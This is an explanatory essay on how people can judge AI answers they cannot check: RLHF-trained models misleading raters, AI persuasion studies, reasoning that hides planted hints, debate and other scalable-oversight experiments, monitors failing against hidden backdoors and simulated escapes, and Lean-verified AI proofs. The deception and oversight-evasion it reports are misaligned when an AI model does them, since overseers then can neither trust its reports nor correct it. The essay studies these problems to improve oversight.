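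The original team replied to a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, saying they withheld the passage from the rater to imitate people who have no time to read it. Withholding the passage makes the experiment weak evidence about ordinary chatbot training, in which raters can often tell whether an answer is right. The experiment is more relevant to conclusions that nobody can check, because raters can then reward only how an answer sounds. The comparison is imperfect even there, because Wen's model usually lacked the information it needed to be right, while a more capable AI may have that information and find the truth easier to argue for.

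### Persuasion without accuracy

Other researchers have deliberately given people false explanations. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each headline true or false and was wrong in about half the cases. People could change their ratings after seeing its verdict. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

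*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), a preprint of the same study, reports that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a false explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. This doesn't prove that falsehoods are more convincing, because someone who has already rated a true headline as true can't raise that rating much when the AI agrees. Belief in false headlines rose less when the explanation did not logically support the AI's verdict, so readers noticed some bad arguments, but checking an argument's logic doesn't reveal whether its premises are false.

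Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI raised the average donation by 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by 7p.

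The AI models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. At a minute per claim, checking all 37 would have taken about 37 minutes, while the conversation typically lasted 14.

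True and false claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had made things up was barely correlated (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were false. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

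In both studies, the researchers had told the models to persuade, and the policy questions had no agreed right answers. The results therefore don't show how often an ordinary chatbot talks people into mistakes. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. However, someone who acts on a conclusion the same day does so before the effect has faded.

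### When people stop looking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that a convincing explanation can be dangerous even to a careful person. Nobody can investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have investigated enough. Nguyen thinks they use the feeling of clarity, which usually comes with understanding. People who understand something can sort cases quickly, see connections and explain it to others. A system of ideas can give them the same sense of ease without being true. His examples are conspiracy theories and the simple scores that bureaucracies use to measure value. A manipulator also has an advantage because he can design his account to feel clear without making it accurate.

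Hackenburg's experiments fit this view, since the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Wen's experiments fit it less well. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those from before training and still made more mistakes, so stopping too soon doesn't explain the additional mistakes.

Real understanding also feels clear, so people can't protect themselves by distrusting everything that feels clear. A patient can test his understanding by predicting something the chatbot hasn't told him, such as the result of a blood test, and checking whether he was right.

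### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. Readers can follow this reasoning, but it may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

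*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises two studies. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models that used hints disclosed them in only 1–20% of cases. A 2026 study by Young found faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. Training method predicted a model's score better than model size did.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes another test, in which a mistake is inserted into the model's written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on those steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that models can keep writing out reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

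These tests may understate how faithful models' reasoning is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) cites Zaman and Srivastava's objection that many tests treat reasoning as unfaithful merely because it omits something. A hint can affect the answer by changing the reasoning, even if the model never mentions the hint. By other measures, faithfulness can be much higher. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* adds that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. This is encouraging for hard problems, though a model could need most of its written steps and still omit something that influenced how it chose between them.

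How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants from the reasoning. A sound proof supports an answer even if the model guessed the answer before writing the proof. For this reason, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to checking a single answer. It matters when the reader can't check the answer and looks for signs of bias in the reasoning. For example, a chatbot may diagnose a sprained toe to please a patient who hopes it is only a sprain, but give only medical reasons. Similarly, an AI could approve another AI system because of a bias that a developer wouldn't see in its stated reasons.

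### What reduces over-reliance

Limiting people's access to an AI's recommendations, so that they have to think for themselves, can make them rely less on wrong ones. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and others that found this when people were choosing healthier food, though the participants also found the task more demanding. Thinking first didn't stop the physicians who used CORA from ignoring good advice.

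When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues showed people the case against its answer as well as the case for it. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Explanations are more promising when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. People may therefore ignore explanations partly because reading them takes as much work as doing the task.

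Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems and a smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. When told to be helpful, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and when told to be sneaky, it earned them for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. Unlike Wen's training, which rewarded answers for being convincing, the helpful role also required them to be correct.

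Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the researchers hadn't used their judgements in training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training had also produced a better deceiver. A model trained only to be correct solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to check. The researchers also needed to know the right answers during training, so whether a model trained this way would write checkable answers to questions nobody can answer depends again on the carry-over probability.

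### Checkable or merely convincing

A checkable explanation gives the reader something to test without relying on the AI again. If a chatbot cites a medical guideline, the patient can find the page and see whether it contains the claim. If the only explanation is that his symptoms are typical of gout, he has to find the typical symptoms elsewhere or ask the chatbot for them.

The explanation should also be hard to produce for a wrong answer. A user can partly test this by opening a new chat and asking for the best case for the opposite conclusion. If the two cases seem equally good, neither should change her mind. If one seems much weaker, that is some evidence against its conclusion, but the AI may have put less effort into it.

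The parts that people can check must also be enough to establish the conclusion. Irving et al. argued that good test results for AI-written safety methods aren't enough without a reason to think the tests would have caught an unsafe system.

A reader who doesn't have time to check all of 37 claims can check a few at random, which is better than letting the AI choose which ones to support with sources. If five of the 37 are false, checking five at random has about a 54% chance of finding at least one false claim.

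Developers can test a type of explanation by showing people right and wrong answers, with and without the explanation, and counting how often they accept each. Suppose the explanation raises acceptance of right answers from 70% to 85% and of wrong answers from 40% to 60%. A person's acceptance is then weaker evidence that an answer is right, because it multiplies the odds by about 1.4 instead of 1.75.

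## Experiments with weak judges and strong AI systems

An explanation usually comes from the same system as the answer it supports, so the reader hears only one side. Researchers have tried adding a second AI system to attack the answer. This is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. *Confirmation bias* lists several others. In self-critique, a system looks for flaws in its own work. In recursive reward modelling, models trained to predict people's ratings rate the work of other models, which can then help train stronger raters.

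Even an ordinary conversation may help. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on test questions than they or the assistant did alone.

### One debate, step by step

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI, acting as reviewer, claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step and says the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library of ready-made code, and says the library doesn't behave as the first AI assumed. The first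 AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number and doesn't need to understand the program.

In a debate, lies may be harder to defend than truths because the opponent chooses where to attack. If a false argument has a million steps, its defender must vouch for both halves, and the opponent picks the half that contains the mistake. After 20 such choices, a single step remains, and the judge checks only that step. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge with little computing power could decide very hard problems correctly in this way, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

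### Stories the judge could not read

Early experimenters made judges weak by hiding a text from them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. They were right 84% of the time after hearing two people debate and 74% after questioning a single human adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When AI systems took those roles, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with the adviser, but the difference was not significant. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and often repeated themselves.

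In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results with a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. They picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story, and a program checked whether each quotation came from the text. When a single adviser replaced the two debaters, it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

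| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making debaters more persuasive raised the accuracy of the language-model judges, while making the adviser more persuasive lowered it. Human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. After one type of debate, they were at least 75% confident on about 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

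In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate would still help if the judge was less capable than the debaters, rather than just missing a text they had. Language models judged nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate again beat a single adviser who was wrong half the time. But on text questions where debaters and judges had the same information, judges did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. Of the two judges that best represented a weaker supervisor, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Much of the benefit that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters passing on parts of the story. When an article was hidden from the judges, debate helped them less than reading the article themselves.

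### When the adviser is usually right

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. They also tested an adviser that chose its own answer, and on the text questions with no hidden article it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent helped judges catch many more of its wrong answers but also led them to reject more of its right ones, so their overall accuracy did not improve.

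*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 Americans judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Each person gave an answer, took part in three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. The adviser lowered it by more than seven points in the mainstream group but raised it by five among sceptics. The sceptics did not do significantly better with debate than with the adviser.

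The study's counts make it possible to estimate how a better adviser would have done. People were right 84% of the time after hearing an adviser argue for the truth and 37% after hearing one argue for a falsehood. If an adviser is right with probability a, their accuracy should be about

0.84 × a + 0.37 × (1 − a)

People's accuracy with an adviser equals the 70.1% they reach with debate when the adviser is right about 70% of the time. With an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would reach about 79%, assuming they reacted to its mistakes as they did in the experiment. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when its record on checkable questions may not carry over to questions people can't check.

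Neither method made people good at judging their own accuracy. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the adviser, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said "50%".

Without an opponent, AI systems seem to argue for false claims almost as persuasively as for true ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems were equally persuasive for true and false claims when listeners were unsure, but had less success with false claims when listeners were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. If debate favours the truth on questions where judges are unsure, this is probably mostly because an opponent argues back.

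### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They used Elo ratings, a chess system that converts the gap between two players' scores into a chance of winning. A player rated 400 points below an opponent at some game should win about one time in 11. The researchers had models play four games and measured how skill at each rose with general ability, using general ability ratings from a site where people compare chatbots. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger model were 400 points ahead in general ability.

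| Game | What the supervisor must do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that a model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

All four rates tend to fall as the gap widens, with debate levelling off at about 50%. Debate looks best only because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.

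The estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Extra steps help when supervisors gain more from general ability than their opponents do. When the game favours the opponent, a single step is best, because each step adds a chance to fail. Long chains of AI systems approving their successors have the same problem.

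These numbers are rough. Engels and colleagues extrapolated from fitted lines rather than observing whole chains, and they told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. A more hopeful result was that, on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading judges.

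### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate depends on an opponent who can find the mistake. Suppose a debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but no known method will find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the range where the smaller factor must lie into ten intervals and claims that each one is empty. His opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If she guesses an interval each round, and he divides her choice into ten for the next, the chance that her interval still contains the factor after six rounds is one in a million.

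Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. In this example the judge could run the quick test, but most long arguments have no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing it.

In their solution, a prover, Alice, breaks her claim into parts, and her opponent, Bob, now acts as an estimator who says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. They repeat this with the part she picked until it is small enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of his error and loses points if she is wrong.

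Bob can now win the argument about the prime without finding the factor. He says that each interval is 90% likely to be empty but that exactly one contains the factor, so Alice's overall claim is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she bets that one of his figures is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

### What the proof assumes

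Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this kind of debate, an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover, even if the prover hides the flaw where neither can find it. However, their bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so in general the method suits arguments that divide into only a few parts at a time.

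The proof assumes that the person judging the last small claim gets it right, and that an honest prover knows the answer to every part of her argument. The argument must also be stable. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most

ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. But if a proof has 100 steps and needs all of them, a 1% chance of error in each can make it certain that one is wrong, so ρ = 100. Bob could use the same objection against this proof as he used against the false claim about the prime, even if the proof is correct.

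Unstable arguments therefore tend to lose, whether or not they are correct. Rejecting them is safer than accepting false arguments, but it could exclude many that people would like to check. Even for a stable argument, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward can be small. It is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, so training would have to respond to very small differences in reward.

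An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Systems that make the same mistakes

Debate and criticism also fail if the systems share a mistake, because then neither will point it out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. In one collection of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement may reflect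 tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, which could make independent systems agree too.

Shared mistakes also distort an AI judge's scores, because the judge accepts wrong answers it would have given too. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that nine AI judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The paper also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

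Correlation can remove most of the value of agreement. Suppose three systems are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all three agree. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. Now suppose that on some share of questions, c, they answer as if they were one system. The odds become

c × 0.8 + (1 − c) × 0.8³ to c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.2³

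| Share of questions answered as one (c) | Odds that a unanimous answer is right | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 20 to 1 | 95.2% |
| 50% | 6 to 1 | 86.3% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a 10% share more than triples the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong, from 1.5% to 4.8%. The figures from Kim and colleagues can't be used to estimate c, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. Estimating c would require the systems' answers to many similar questions with known answers.

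### A judge who is out of her depth

Not having read a story is different from being unable to understand it. Khan's debaters were what Hall calls database experts, because they had read the story and the judges hadn't. An AI whose conclusions nobody can check is more likely to be what Hall calls an analyst expert, with better judgement. Khan's judges could understand any quotation they saw, and a program marked whether it was genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without such verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. Even a genuine quotation might not help a judge who doesn't understand the subject.

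Kenton's questions without a hidden article are closer to this situation, and debate helped much less on them. But the judges were language models, and the debaters had not been trained against each other to win the judge's approval, which was part of the original proposal. Such training might make debaters better at criticizing each other's arguments, or better at deceiving the judge.

In another design, called sandwiching, researchers choose questions that specialists can answer and ordinary people can't. Non-specialists answer them with an AI's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the specialists'. These judges really lack the skill, so the researchers don't have to hide anything from them. But the design still needs specialists who know the answers, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the tasks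 requiring scalable oversight are, by definition, ones people struggle to evaluate.

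## Mathematical proofs that people cannot follow

A program can check a mathematical proof that nobody could follow, so people can establish that a conclusion is correct without understanding why it is true. Since 1976, long before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians have argued about whether to accept such conclusions.

### Two proofs too long to check by hand

The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of computers. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. The computers then spent more than 1,000 hours checking that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest map that needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists.

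The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians count as a proof. Until then, he said, they could survey a proof, meaning they could read it through and see that it worked. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this one, so believing the theorem meant relying on something like an experiment. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. In Tymoczko's view, appealing to the computer has the same form as appealing to Simon, and is more acceptable only because people have evidence that computers are reliable.

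Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that a proof nobody can survey is still a proof. This seems right, but it leaves open how people should check a proof they can't survey.

The Kepler conjecture states that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined about 250 pages of argument with a large computer calculation. Twelve referees spent several years checking it, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not finish. Hales and a team of colleagues therefore rewrote the whole proof in a form that formal proof checkers could verify, and finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem.

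### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Most of the recent AI work in mathematics uses a proof checker called Lean. An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. For example, one of its rules allows an author who has proved A, and has proved that A implies B, to conclude B. The author can find the steps by any method, including guessing or asking an AI, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

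Checking a proof with a kernel removes the problem of length. If a human reader has an independent 0.01% chance of missing an error at each step, she has only about a 37% chance of missing nothing over 10,000 steps (0.9999^10,000). A kernel without faults is as reliable on the last step as on the first. A kernel could have a fault, but programmers have written independent versions, so people can run the same proof through more than one.

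Formal checking also makes the author's reliability irrelevant to whether the proof works. People can accept a Lean proof from a system that often lies, without knowing its track record or estimating whether that record applies to the new proof. They still need to check three things that Lean's kernel can't.

One question is whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine an AI translating "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writing "prime" instead of "odd". Lean would accept a correct proof about primes, and nothing in the result would reveal the mistake.

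People must also check the definitions behind the statement. In Lean's main library, the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention. Bastounis and colleagues use this to build a theorem about the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean takes n to be 0 and accepts the theorem, although the original sentence was about a number that doesn't exist.

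Finally, someone must check that the author added no extra assumptions. Lean lets authors declare new axioms, or write "sorry" in place of a missing step. This is the easiest of the three checks, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

An AI can't be left to check the translation either, judging by what happened at Meta. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the company announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to confirm that the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, then went through a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and reported that none was accurate.

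### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is whether a fluid obeying these equations can start out moving smoothly and then reach unlimited speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together as agents, took 88 hours to find a shrinking, ever faster vortex that does this. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

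In OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. Two of the official problem's four versions allow such a force, and proving either one would settle the problem. Someone who had only read that AI "solved Navier–Stokes" might assume the proof shows that a fluid could reach unlimited speed with no force acting on it, but it doesn't. A person has to read the theorem's statement to find this out, but doesn't have to read the proof.

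OpenAI published the Lean code, so anyone can run the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". By 22 September, few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the code had compiled as expected and that the community's consensus was based on that.

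The same mathematicians had learned little from the 166-page paper that accompanied the code. Gómez-Serrano said it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any understanding from it. So their main reason for accepting the theorem was a check that did not depend on their understanding the paper.

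### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

The Lean code does not also certify the paper, as Bastounis and colleagues showed on 6 October. In a simple first test, they gave ChatGPT a true statement about a polynomial with a false proof, which factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors instead, so the Lean proof compiled.

They then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives (its rates of change, the rates at which those change, and so on) using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the code also use different arguments to limit the effect of pressure, and they reach different bounds.

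Neither difference shows that the paper is wrong. Its reason for needing only four extra derivatives is short and seems sound. The function is a sum of waves, and with four extra derivatives the size of a wave of frequency k shrinks like 1/k³. The number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute about 1/k². The total over all frequencies is therefore finite. The Lean code uses a slightly more wasteful argument that is also valid.

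Bastounis and colleagues explain how such differences arise. An AI that formalises a paper uses it as a guide and keeps revising its Lean proof until the checker accepts it. The checker doesn't test whether the proof follows the paper's argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

The study does not claim that the paper is wrong, and it accepts that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

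The study does undermine the Lean code as evidence for anything else in the paper. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in her own work must check it herself. A student who reads the paper to learn why fluids can behave this way may be relying on an argument that contains an error. The paper resembles the AI models' written reasoning in the experiments with planted hints, because a reader can't assume the stated reasons are the ones that support the answer.

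Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text may define a number in a way that makes sense only if a certain equation has no solutions, and no program can decide this for all equations. People can't either, but they can often tell whether a particular translation is right, so this limit matters less in practice than it may appear to. The greater difficulty is the amount of work that checking takes. Bastounis and colleagues found it very time-consuming to compare the code and paper carefully, even though GPT-6 Astra had also pointed out both discrepancies when asked. They mention a recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic's AI that runs to 13 million lines.

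### Hundreds of manuscripts

On the day the study appeared, OpenAI published 722 more mathematical manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many had Lean proofs. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs might contain errors.

Readers of a manuscript without a Lean proof have to rely on the model's track record. Its record on manuscripts with Lean proofs may not apply to the others. If the model tried to formalise all its results and succeeded only with some, the rest may include a larger share of mistakes, because a false theorem can't be proved in Lean. Outside mathematicians could get better evidence by choosing 20 of the remaining manuscripts at random and trying to formalise them. The successes would show how often the model's theorems are true, but not how often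 its written arguments are sound, because a formalisation can repair a bad argument.

A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is original, either. Scientific American reports that experts who read an earlier, nearly 250-page paper on GPT-6 Astra's results were frustrated that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

### Yang–Mills and the committee of physicists

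Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. Solving its Millennium Prize Problem requires proving both that the theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically consistent without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating needles in any number of dimensions, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption in computer science. It published the last two but gave the 1,147-page Yang–Mills manuscript to five physicists, who kept it private while they assessed it.

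The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because people need to read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses to know what has been proved, while the kernel checks the rest.

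But the committee's conclusion depends on what the problem requires, and Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputed it within days. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he points out that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also proves certain properties of the result. Weak existence means showing that a series of approximations approaches some limit, without showing enough about what that limit is like. Woit says OpenAI's system proved only this. A commenter on an earlier post of his, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, had explained that this matters because the approximations might turn out to be a complicated way of reaching a theory in which particles never interact.

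Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Edward Witten, was on the committee, which gives the committee's reading some weight. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Neither fact resolves Woit's objection, and rerunning the Lean code wouldn't either. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the properties that the official description requires.

By 26 November the committee had released the manuscript after widespread criticism. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says its assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims, and its assessments of the other material are highly incomplete. OpenAI had said the other material included a completion of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. Woit replies that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. If he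 is right, OpenAI's description would be misleading even if every step of the proof were correct.

### What mathematicians asked of the companies

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, said that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, they wrote that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding, which takes time and human interaction. In the full text, which Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* printed in Romanian, they object to companies using open problems merely to measure how good their models are.

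Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects these objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that mathematicians already accept results no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages by many authors. He thinks mathematicians could collectively interpret AI proofs in the same way.

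The medallists and Nguyen don't disagree about whether people should believe the theorems. An engineer who needs to know only whether a theorem is true can accept a good Lean proof and move on. Mathematicians often want a proof for its methods, which they can use on other problems, and a certificate doesn't provide those.

OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and share new results. NPR reported that the group would not advise OpenAI on the pace of its work in mathematics. The group went beyond this role in its recommendations on releasing AI-generated mathematics, asking AI companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" (quoted by Woit in an update to *A Modest Proposal*) and to publish how they obtained their results. It later called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills proof.

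People can check a proof in Lean without knowing how an AI found it. That information is more useful for the manuscripts without Lean proofs, because a company may have published only the solutions that looked best.

### Where there is no proof checker

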